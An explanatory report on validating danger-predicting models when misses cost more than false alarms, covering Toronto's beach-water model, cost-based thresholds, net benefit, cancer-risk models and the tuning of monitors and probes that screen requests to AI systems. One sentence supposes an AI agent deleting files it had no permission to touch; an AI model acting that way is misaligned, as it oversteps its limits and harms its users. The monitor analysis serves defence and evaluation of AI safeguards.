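# Validating Predictive Models When Missing a Danger Costs More Than a False Alarm

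## Missed dangers and false alarms: the terms needed to judge a predictor

A predictive model uses what people know about a case to predict something they don't yet know, such as whether a patient has sepsis, whether a borrower will default, or whether someone is trying to misuse an AI system. Validating the model means testing its predictions on cases not used to build it. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and when a model guards against a danger, its mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Sending a patient with sepsis home usually does far more harm than keeping a healthy one for another blood test.

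### Toronto's beach-water model

Toronto samples the water at its beaches every summer day for *E. coli*, a bacterium found in sewage, and warns people not to swim when the level passes 100 per 100 millilitres. The laboratory needs up to 24 hours, so for years the city based each day's warning on the previous day's sample. In June 2022 the public health department began relying instead on a machine-learning model at its two dirtiest beaches, Sunnyside and Marie Curtis Park East. The model, from the Montreal start-up Cann Forecast, estimated the current day's water quality from rainfall, temperature, wind direction and similar readings.

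*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* reports that Cann Forecast, the developer of Toronto's tool, claimed over 90% accuracy, yet the beaches stayed open on a majority of the days when the water was unsafe. The finding about unsafe days comes from an analysis of the city's water samples by the technology news outlet The Information, in *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022). The accuracy claim is less certain. The Information quotes Cann Forecast's website as advertising advisories that were "90% accurate on average", not over 90%. WWF-Canada's profile of the company, *CANN Forecast*, describes the tool as "90% more accurate than traditional methods", which is a different claim. Neither phrase specifies which beaches or days it covers, or how many of the mistakes left unsafe beaches open rather than closing safe ones.

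The Sunnyside figures are much firmer, and a city spokesperson confirmed them. Of 94 days, the water was unsafe on 50 and safe on 44. The model identified 19 of the 50 unsafe days, and officials opened the beach on the other 31. The method it replaced, which used the previous day's laboratory result, would have missed 23 unsafe days. The Information does not report how many safe days the model classified as unsafe. Even if there were none, the model was right on only 63 of the 94 days (19 + 44), or 67%, compared with the advertised 90%.

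Faulty weather data was partly to blame. In mid-August, officials discovered that the model had been using it for Sunnyside. The 31 missed days therefore reflect the whole system as the city ran it, and a corrected model might have done better. The commentary's claim that officials never checked the model's performance over the summer is slightly overstated, since a member of a local water-monitoring group told The Information that the manager in charge had acknowledged problems to her in July. But the city did not act on them. According to the Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming* (2022), the model's output overrode laboratory tests even when the tests showed high bacteria levels, and Marie Curtis once opened with a count nearly four and a half times the limit.

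The city later said that staff had reviewed each forecast and made the final decision, but the flags it posted never differed from the model's predictions. The pilot ended after one season. The City of Toronto's *About Beach Water Quality* describes a return to laboratory tests in 2023 and a plan to have an improved model working by summer 2025. The city's *Beach Water Quality* (2020), revised in June 2026, describes daily sampling with the usual delay and mentions no model.

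### Two directions of error

The department told the Toronto Star that conditions may have improved since the last sample, in which case the old method of relying on day-old samples would keep a clean beach closed. This concern about unnecessary warnings may well have been justified, but day-old samples also miss dangers. Wisconsin Sea Grant's *Virtual Beach* cites Mednick and Watermolen's analysis of Great Lakes beaches from 2008 to 2010, which found nearly 3,000 unnecessary advisories or closures and at least 4,500 missed ones. A method can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, and a single accuracy figure will not show this.

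Engineers who build automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants have long distinguished missed dangers from false alarms. Their field is functional safety, which *Functional safety*, from the British workplace regulator HSE, defines as the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The field's general benchmark is the international standard IEC 61508. As Iddir (2015) paraphrases its definitions in *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function*, a failure is dangerous if it could put the safety system in a dangerous state or stop it doing its job, and safe if it could do neither. A shutdown valve that sticks open has failed dangerously, while a relay that opens and halts the plant when nothing is wrong has failed safely. The handbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* notes that many people dislike the term "safe" here, since there is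 nothing safe about such a nuisance trip.

Predictors' errors can be divided the same way. A *fail-dangerous error* leads people to treat a dangerous case as safe, and a *fail-safe error* leads them to treat a safe case as dangerous. Sunnyside's 31 open days were fail-dangerous errors. They would have been even if no swimmer had fallen ill, because the definition depends on the risk people are exposed to rather than the harm that results.

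Iddir's engineering definitions concern equipment that has stopped performing its function, but a predictor can make either kind of error even when every part is working, because the information it receives does not fully separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Repairing faults, such as one in the weather feed, will therefore reduce the errors but will not generally remove them.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

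Most predictors give each case a *score*, a number that is higher when the case looks more dangerous. Someone then picks a *decision threshold*, and the predictor flags every case that scores at or above it and clears the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more safe ones, so whoever sets it is choosing a balance between missed dangers and false alarms.

The definition of danger often has its own cut-off. Toronto's limit of 100 *E. coli* per 100 millilitres is stricter than the 200 that Ontario and the federal government use. Water at 150 counts as dangerous only under Toronto's limit, so switching limits would change the number of dangerous days the model misses, even if the model stayed the same.

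Once everyone agrees on the threshold and on what counts as dangerous, each case falls into one of four groups. For example, suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 requests to an AI system, 100 of which are dangerous. The monitor misses 5% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

| Invented monitor | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,094 |
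| Cleared | 5 (false negatives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, and what matters in each is the number at the bottom of the fraction.

- *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are dangerous: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases that the predictor clears: 5 in 100, or 5%.
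- The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of safe cases that it flags: 9,999 in 999,900, or 1%.
- The *false omission rate* is the share of cleared cases that are in fact dangerous: 5 in 989,906, or about one in 198,000.

The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both have the same five missed requests in the numerator. The miss rate divides them by the number of dangerous requests, while the false omission rate divides them by the number of requests the monitor cleared. The false omission rate therefore measures how far to trust a clearance, and it depends heavily on prevalence. If 10,000 of the million requests were dangerous and the monitor's miss and false alarm rates stayed the same, it would clear 500 dangerous requests among 980,600, or about one in 2,000. A cleared request would then be roughly a hundred times more likely to be dangerous.

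The monitor's accuracy is (95 + 989,901) / 1,000,000, or 99.0%. A rule that cleared every request would be 99.99% accurate but miss every dangerous one.

Sunnyside is at the other extreme of prevalence, with 50 unsafe days in 94, or 53%. The model missed 31 of those 50 days, a miss rate of 62%, compared with 46% for the day-old samples. Its false alarm rate is unknown because nobody published the number of safe days on which the beach closed. The model cleared 31 unsafe days and at most 44 safe ones, so its false omission rate, the share of clearances that were wrong, was at least 31 in 75, or 41%.

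### Calibration, discrimination and three sets of data

Some predictors give their scores as probabilities, which can also be checked for *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the cases that a well-calibrated predictor puts at 20%, about one in five is dangerous. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank dangerous cases above safe ones. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

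A predictor can be well calibrated without discriminating well, or discriminate well without being well calibrated. If the invented monitor gave every request the same probability, 0.01%, it would be perfectly calibrated over the million requests but unable to tell them apart, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Now suppose that a monitor ranks requests well and flags any that score 1% or above, but an update makes all its probabilities ten times too low. It still ranks the requests in the same order, but a request that used to score 5% now scores 0.5%, so the monitor clears it, along with every other request that used to score between 1% and 10%. A calibration fault can therefore cause fail-dangerous errors without changing the AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination.

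All of these quantities are estimated from data, and the choice of data matters a great deal. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why engineers have to estimate error rates by testing. The correct behaviour of a machine-learned component is specified only by examples, which can never cover every possible input, and formal proof does not scale to large neural networks.

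Developers normally keep three sets of labelled cases. The model learns from the *training set*. The developer uses the *calibration set*, which is kept out of training, only to choose the decision threshold (despite the set's name, the model's scores need not be calibrated). The *test set* is kept out of both steps and supplies the error rates that the developer reports. The calibration set can't also supply these rates, because the threshold was chosen partly for how well it happened to fit those cases. A threshold that caught 95 of 100 dangerous calibration cases may catch fewer of the next hundred.

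The difference between a model's performance on the data used to build it and its performance on new cases is the *generalisation gap*. It is a *one-sided gap* when most of the errors on new cases have the same sign. For predictors of danger, this usually means that the predicted risk is too low. Some of Toronto's drop from an advertised 90% to at most 67% may be a generalisation gap. But the advertisement described no data, and the faulty weather feed and the unusual dirtiness of the beach could also have contributed, so nobody can say how much of the drop is due to each.

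### Monitors and forecasts

The hypothetical monitor classifies requests one at a time, much as the Toronto model classified days. AI developers also need a second kind of safety predictor, one that forecasts how often a system will fail once many people are using it. For example, it might forecast how many dangerous requests per million the monitor will miss, or how often an AI agent will delete files it had no permission to touch. This kind of predictor estimates a rate for a whole deployment, and people use that rate to decide whether to deploy the system.

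A monitor makes a fail-dangerous error when it clears a dangerous case. A forecast makes one when its predicted rate is so low that people accept a deployment they would have refused had they known the true rate. Suppose the developer of the invented system will launch only if at most 10 dangerous requests per million get past the monitor. With 100 dangerous requests per million and a miss rate of 5%, the forecast is 5 missed requests per million, and the launch goes ahead. If the miss rate on real traffic is 20%, the true figure is 20 per million. If the monitor performs as tested but users send 300 dangerous requests per million, the true figure is 15. Both figures exceed the limit of 10, so the forecast was fail-dangerous in both cases, even though the monitor's measured miss rate was correct in the second.

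A forecast that is too low does not always lead the developer to launch a system that fails the standard. A forecast of 12 against a true rate of 30 is badly wrong, but the developer refuses the launch either way because both numbers are over the limit. The error still casts doubt on the method, since the same bias could put the next forecast under the limit when the true rate is over it. A fail-safe error is a forecast that blocks a system that met the standard, such as a forecast of 12 against a true rate of 4.

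Evidence also builds up faster for the monitor than for the forecast. The monitor produces a million verdicts, which with enough labelling can fill in all four cells of its table. Because the forecast is a single number per deployment, a developer with three deployments has only three errors from which to judge whether its forecasts tend to be too low.

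## Set the cost of each error and derive the threshold

The invented monitor missed 5 dangerous requests and flagged 9,999 safe ones. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much more harm a missed request does than a false alarm. Error rates don't measure that, so someone has to judge it. A short calculation then gives the best decision threshold.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let C_FN be the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Take a case that is dangerous with probability p. Clearing it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of clearing it is p × C_FN. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging costs no more than clearing when

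(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the rule:

**flag the case when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so they need not be measured in money.

The usual reference for this rule in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which covers classification when some errors cost more than others. The rule appeared earlier in medicine, and Rothblum and Yona's *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 work. Under this rule, it can be right to treat a case as dangerous when it is probably safe. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

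Correct decisions often do have costs. A patient whose cancer is found in time still goes through surgery. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the full formula, where C_TP is the cost of correctly flagging a dangerous case and C_TN the cost of correctly clearing a safe one:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

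This threshold has the same form as the simple rule. C_FP − C_TN is the extra cost of flagging a safe case rather than clearing it, and C_FN − C_TP is the saving from flagging a dangerous one.

All four costs should be measured from the same baseline. Elkan illustrates the problem of mixed baselines with a German credit dataset, whose published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whoever the applicant is. The 1 is profit the bank never made, so it should be recorded as a gain from lending to customers who repay. This change leaves the threshold at 1 in 6, because the differences in the formula stay the same, but it alters the totals. Elkan compares a bank that makes each of the four possible decisions once with a bank that lends to four customers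 who all repay. The banks' cash differs by 8, but their total published costs differ by only 6.

### Ovarian cancer: what a 10% threshold accepts

ADNEX is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Wynants and colleagues score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for an unnecessary operation and 0 for a correct clearance. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the percentage by 80 points, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. For colorectal cancer, Rothblum and Yona quote losses of 100 for a miss, 11 for a detected cancer and 1 for a false alarm, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 89), or 1.1%.

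Doctors often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that choosing advanced surgery at this threshold means accepting up to nine false positives per true positive. They also report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations to treat one cancer properly, about thirteen times the 1.5 accepted at 40%.

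Nine per true positive is the exchange rate for a patient right at the threshold. The average over all flagged patients is much lower, since most of them have a risk well above 10%. In the ADNEX data that Wynants and colleagues analyse, where 41% of tumours were malignant, the 10% threshold produced fewer than one false positive for every two true positives. Their figures show how the error rates change as the threshold rises:

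| Threshold | False positives accepted per true positive, at the threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 2% | 39% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% | 30% |
| 20% | 4 | 7% | 20% |
| 31% | 2.2 | 12% | 15% |
| 41% | 1.4 | 17% | 12% |
| 50% | 1 | 24% | 10% |

No row is best on statistical grounds alone. The 31% threshold produced the fewest errors in total, but choosing it for that reason means implicitly treating a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should rest on medical arguments, and that the weight given to each error may differ between patients, health systems and even clinicians.

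### When the probabilities are wrong or the costs vary

The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, and ADNEX's appear not to have been entirely so, judging by the table. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes would be 50%, apart from chance variation, but here it was 31%. By a rough calculation from the rounded rates, about 62% of the tumours that ADNEX placed between 31% and 50% were malignant. Its predictions in that range were too low, so a doctor using a 50% threshold would have cleared many patients whose true risk was above it. Predictions around 10%, the threshold that doctors often use, were much closer to the true risk, so that threshold was less affected.

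Rothblum and Yona consider how to choose a threshold when some miscalibration is likely but its direction is unknown. Suppose the rule gives a threshold of 5% and a patient's predicted risk is 4%. Withholding treatment could be a serious mistake if the model has underestimated the risk, whereas treating the patient wastes comparatively little if the model has overestimated it. They assume a maximum calibration error and calculate the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret, the largest possible loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. When misses cost far more than false alarms, this threshold is lower than the one from the simple rule. The method requires a believable limit on the calibration error, which a developer won't have without testing the model on realistic cases.

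The simple rule also assumes that every miss does equal harm, but in card fraud the loss depends on the size of the payment. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $5,000 payment when it reaches 2.3%. The same problem arises if a monitor of AI requests uses one threshold for both petty scams and attacks on a power grid. Its operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of danger, provided the monitor can distinguish them.

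### Pricing the invented monitor

Suppose the operator of the invented monitor decides that a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. With one false alarm as the unit of cost, the three available policies come out as follows:

| Policy | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the monitor | 9,999 | 5 × 1,000 | 14,999 |
| Clear everything | 0 | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 |
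| Flag everything | 999,900 | 0 | 999,900 |

Clearing everything, though the most accurate policy, costs almost seven times as much as using the monitor.

The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but it doesn't need to be exact. The monitor beats both clearing everything and flagging everything as long as a miss costs between about 105 and about 198,000 times as much as a false alarm. An operator who can't decide between 500 and 50,000 should still use the monitor.

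Choosing the monitor's threshold requires a more precise estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a lower threshold would cut the miss rate from 5% to 2% but raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. It would catch 3 more dangerous requests but produce 19,998 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 6,666 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio is 1,000, the operator should leave the threshold alone, and if it is 10,000, they should lower it. Net benefit, a measure of a predictor's usefulness, uses the same ratio to weigh both errors in a single score.

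### Weights on error rates are not costs per case

Developers often express their priorities as weights on the miss rate and the false alarm rate. These weights look like costs but mean something different, as the formula for expected cost in Feng, Zhou and Tong's *Imbalanced classification* (2020) makes clear. In this report's terms, the expected cost per case is

C_FN × prevalence × miss rate + C_FP × (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate.

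The weight on the miss rate is therefore the cost of a miss multiplied by the prevalence. When danger is rare, a small weight can represent a very large cost. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, multiply their costs by the error rates alone and note that some other papers also include prevalence, so a "cost" of 10 may mean quite different things in different papers.

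Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) choose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on misses. These weights can be misleading because they seem to imply that a false alarm matters ten times as much as a miss.

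Dividing each weight by the share of traffic it applies to gives the cost per case. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a miss costs 5 / 0.0001 = 50,000 and a false alarm costs 50 / 0.9999, or about 50. A miss therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms, the same ratio as in the invented example. The prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 in 1,000, a miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms, and at 1 in a million, about 100,000. If more than 1 request in 11 were an attack, a miss really would count less than a false alarm.

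A third weight, of 2, applies to false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Kramár and colleagues explain that flagging these occasionally is acceptable, but flagging ordinary prompts should almost never happen. However, if hard negatives are less than 1/25 as common as ordinary prompts, a weight of 2 makes each false alarm on a hard negative count for more than one on an ordinary prompt. This weight affects only the final test score, because the data used to choose the threshold contain no hard negatives.

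The team adjusted its weights in response to error rates rather than deriving them from an estimate of harm. An earlier version gave misses a weight of 1, equivalent to about 200 false alarms per miss at the assumed prevalence, and the team raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. Adjusting weights until the error rates look acceptable is a reasonable way to find out what people want, but the final weights should still be converted into the number of false alarms treated as equal to one miss, so that others can judge whether the trade-off makes sense.

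Feng and colleagues mention a shortcut for people who don't know the costs, which is to set the cost of a false alarm to 1 and the cost of a miss to the number of safe cases per dangerous case. For the invented monitor, a miss would cost as much as 9,999 false alarms. The threshold then always equals the prevalence, and the two error rates get equal weight. The shortcut accounts for how rare the danger is but not how harmful it is, so missing a nuisance would cost the same as missing an equally rare catastrophe.

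### Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer

So far the predictor has had to flag or clear every case. Often it can also pass a case to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can leave a case undecided.

A review has its own cost, C_R. If reviewers never made mistakes, a case would be worth reviewing whenever C_R was lower than both the expected cost of clearing it and the expected cost of flagging it. The predictor would therefore clear cases with a predicted probability below C_R / C_FN, flag those above 1 − C_R / C_FP, and send the rest to a reviewer. If a review costs a fifth as much as a false alarm, the invented monitor would clear requests below 0.02%, flag those above 80%, and send the rest for review.

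Real reviewers miss some dangerous requests. If they miss one in ten but never flag a safe request, the lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one falls from 80% to about 0.8% because each miss does so much harm. Above that level, the risk that a reviewer will wrongly clear a dangerous request outweighs the false alarms the review would prevent. A fallible reviewer should therefore not be able to overrule the monitor on most of the requests the monitor flags.

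Reviewers who don't have time for every case between the two thresholds should take those where a review saves the most. With perfect reviewers, the saving is greatest at the original threshold of about 0.1%, where clearing and flagging have the same expected cost. An operator could reduce the number of reviews by adding a fixed charge to each one, but Alves and colleagues object that a fixed charge doesn't adjust when the team's size changes with shifts and days off. Their system instead estimates how likely each reviewer is to be wrong about each case, then assigns cases within the capacity available at the time. They also train the classifier on all cases, because one that specialised in the cases it keeps would do badly when reviewers were absent and it had to decide the others.

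In tests on fraud alerts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But the nine analysts on each team were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how real reviewers would perform late in a long shift. A model can also provide the second opinion. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to send a probe's uncertain cases to a larger, more expensive language model.

### A ceiling on the miss rate instead of a price

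Many people would rather not assign a cost to a miss. *Neyman-Pearson classification* lets them cap the rate of the more serious error, for example by allowing a miss rate of at most 5%, and minimise the other error rate within that limit. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, says that clinical practice already works this way, because some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, "resist precise cost quantification". Li and colleagues call it "ethically impossible" to specify the cost of telling a cancer patient that they are healthy.

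Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed requirements of this kind because a rule such as finding at least 90% of cancers can imply very different decision thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the false alarm rate. The invented monitor misses 5% of dangerous requests, however common they are. Suppose that a score exactly at its cut-off is ten times as common among dangerous requests as among safe ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a request with that score has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so the cut-off is right only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, a request with the same score has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, and the cut-off is right only if a miss is about ten times as bad.

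A fixed ceiling can therefore be too lax when danger becomes more common. If prevalence rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a monitor can stay within its 5% ceiling and still let through a hundred times as many dangerous requests. Under the cost approach, the threshold stays at 0.1% but each request's probability of being dangerous rises, so the monitor flags more requests. Elkan gives a formula for updating these probabilities, which assumes that dangerous and safe cases each look the same as before.

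Li and colleagues point out that, if the true error rates were known, every ceiling on an error rate would correspond to some pair of error costs that gives the same ideal classifier. So someone who finds it immoral to assign a cost to a missed cancer still does so implicitly by choosing a 5% ceiling rather than a 1% one.

The better argument for a ceiling is that it is practical to apply, because a miss rate can be measured on dangerous cases alone, without knowing the prevalence or having calibrated probabilities. The developer of a monitor for AI misuse, for example, can collect attacks but may have little idea how common they are in real traffic. A ceiling is also easy for a regulator to specify and for an outsider to check, although a classifier that meets it on tuning data will often exceed the ceiling on new cases.

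The two approaches work best together. People who can't name an exact ratio of false alarms to prevented misses can usually give limits. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest and largest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true positive. The operator can then set a ceiling and check that the ratio it implies falls within those limits at every plausible prevalence. Suppose the invented monitor's operator would accept between 500 and 5,000 false alarms to prevent one miss. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the 5% ceiling implies a ratio of about 1,000, which is within the limits. At 1 in 1,000, the ratio falls to about 100, which is below the lower limit, so the operator should tighten the ceiling.

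## Choose measures that show the costly error

Suppose two models screen the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. Model A catches 95% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Model B catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. Each has one fixed cut-off, so it labels each case dangerous or safe but gives no probability.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases missed | 5 | 20 |
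| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 93.5% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Youden index | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

B has better accuracy and F1 than A, and the models tie on the other two measures, but B misses four times as many dangerous cases. Switching from B to A catches 15 more dangerous cases and adds 135 false alarms, or nine for each extra catch. A is therefore the better model if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better if it is less. Readers can't calculate this threshold from the last four rows of the table.

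### What the standard measures leave out

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. The lecture notes *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* include a simple model that predicts diabetes in Pima women from their blood pressure and whether they have ever been pregnant. With a 50% threshold, it classifies 214 of 332 women (64%) correctly but misses 99 of the 109 who have diabetes. Predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would have been correct for 67% of the women. The notes recommend publishing that kind of baseline next to any table of accuracies.

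*F1* combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous cases that the model flags. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Misses and false alarms again have equal weight. The formula omits correctly cleared cases, so the score depends on which class is labeled "positive". If the safe cases were the positives, model A's F1 would rise from 0.51 to 0.89 with the same predictions.

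F1 can be especially misleading when danger is rare. The invented monitor, which catches 95 of 100 dangerous requests but raises 9,999 false alarms, has an F1 of 0.02. A stricter cut-off that caught only 50 of them, with 50 false alarms, would raise F1 to 0.50. But if one miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the total harm would more than triple, from the equivalent of 14,999 false alarms to 50,050.

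The *Youden index* is the share of dangerous cases caught minus the false alarm rate. Like the shortcut for unknown costs, it gives the two error rates equal weight, so it implies a threshold equal to the prevalence. In this example the prevalence is 10%, and A and B tie at that threshold.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases. With a single cut-off, it is the average of the share of dangerous cases caught and the share of safe cases cleared, so A and B tie here too. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and it also depends only on the ranking. Neither area can therefore show that every probability is too low. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would change neither area.

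### Net benefit puts the costs back

Net benefit follows from the costs of a miss, C_FN, and a false alarm, C_FP. Compared with clearing all n cases, a predictor saves C_FN on every true positive and spends C_FP on every false positive. Its average saving per case is

(C_FN × TP − C_FP × FP) / n.

Dividing by C_FN expresses the saving in dangerous cases caught. At the cost-minimising threshold t, the ratio C_FP / C_FN equals t / (1 − t), which gives

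**net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).**

At a 10% threshold, model A's net benefit is 0.095 − 0.180 × 1/9 = 0.075, equivalent to catching 75 dangerous cases per 1,000 with no false alarms. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation to working out an importer's profit, which requires an exchange rate because income is in one currency and spending in another. Here the exchange rate is the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one dangerous case.

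| Threshold | False alarms accepted per catch | Model A | Model B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.050 | 0.069 | −0.125 |

Clearing everything always has a net benefit of zero. A is the better choice at 5% and B at 20%.

Net benefit can never exceed the prevalence, so it looks small when danger is rare. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the invented monitor's net benefit is 85 per million, out of a possible 100 per million. Dividing by the prevalence gives a standardised value of 0.85, which is easier to compare between places with different prevalences. Some decision scientists object that this hides how much more good a model does where danger is more common.

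A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to account for the consequences of decisions using only the data on which a model is tested. The plot also has lines for flagging everything and for flagging nothing, and a model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both. For a model that outputs probabilities, changing the threshold changes both the exchange rate and which cases the model flags.

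Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer, and doctors usually biopsy them all. A model with an AUROC of 0.79 has the highest net benefit at most risk thresholds, but biopsying everyone is slightly better at thresholds below 2% or 3%. The net benefit curve stops at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Limiting the range matters because a model has no practical advantage if it is better only at thresholds nobody would use.

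When the usual policy is to flag everything, net benefit can also be expressed as false alarms avoided. In the prostate example, using the model at a 10% threshold is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a high-grade cancer. The actual results can still include misses. At a 5% threshold, for example, model A avoids 720 false alarms per 1,000 cases but misses 5 dangerous cases. Each miss cancels out 19 avoided alarms, so the result is equivalent to avoiding 625 false alarms with no misses.

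Net benefit alone can therefore hide the number of misses. A and B both score 0.075 at the 10% threshold, although one misses 5 dangerous cases and the other 20. Developers should publish the miss rate and false alarm rate alongside net benefit.

A validation report should show how uncertain its estimates are. Vickers and colleagues argue that the best choice is generally the option with the highest expected value, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus route that has been faster on average. This makes sense when someone has to choose now, but less so when a developer could postpone a launch and collect more examples of the danger. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help decide whether more research is needed.

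### Thirty-two measures and one correction

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) assesses 32 measures on two properties. A measure is *proper* if, on average, a model with the wrong probabilities can't score better than one with the right probabilities. It has a clear focus if it either describes statistical performance alone or weights errors by the harm they cause. Seventeen measures have both properties, fourteen have one, and only F1 has neither.

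Accuracy fails the first test at most thresholds. If the threshold is 10%, a model with correct probabilities flags many cases that are probably safe. A model that underestimates the risk flags fewer of them, so it is right more often. The review shows this happening with ADNEX, in a group of 894 women of whom 434 had malignant tumours. That was 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. The authors corrected the probabilities by refitting them to the same women's outcomes, which left the ranking unchanged. The table shows the results at a 10% threshold, with the corrected counts worked out from the published rates:

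| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 20 | about 7 |
| Benign tumours flagged | 164 | about 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Youden index | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The correction caught about 13 more cancers and flagged about 105 more benign tumours, or roughly eight for each extra cancer. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false alarms per cancer found, so the correction was barely worthwhile. Net benefit rose very slightly, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points. A developer who relied on accuracy, F1 or the Youden index would have rejected the correction.

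The review recommends four displays: the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks with dangerous and safe cases shown separately. The last plot shows whether the missed cases scored just below the threshold or far below it. A calibration plot compares predicted risks with observed frequencies across the whole range, and ADNEX's plot showed risks that were too low almost everywhere. The expected calibration error, a common summary of such a plot, averages the absolute differences, so ADNEX's value of 0.091 would have been the same if its risks had been too high by the same amounts. The ratio of observed to predicted cancers, 1.23, shows that the risks were too low overall, although errors in different parts of the range can cancel out. The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme, but not whether they are too low overall.

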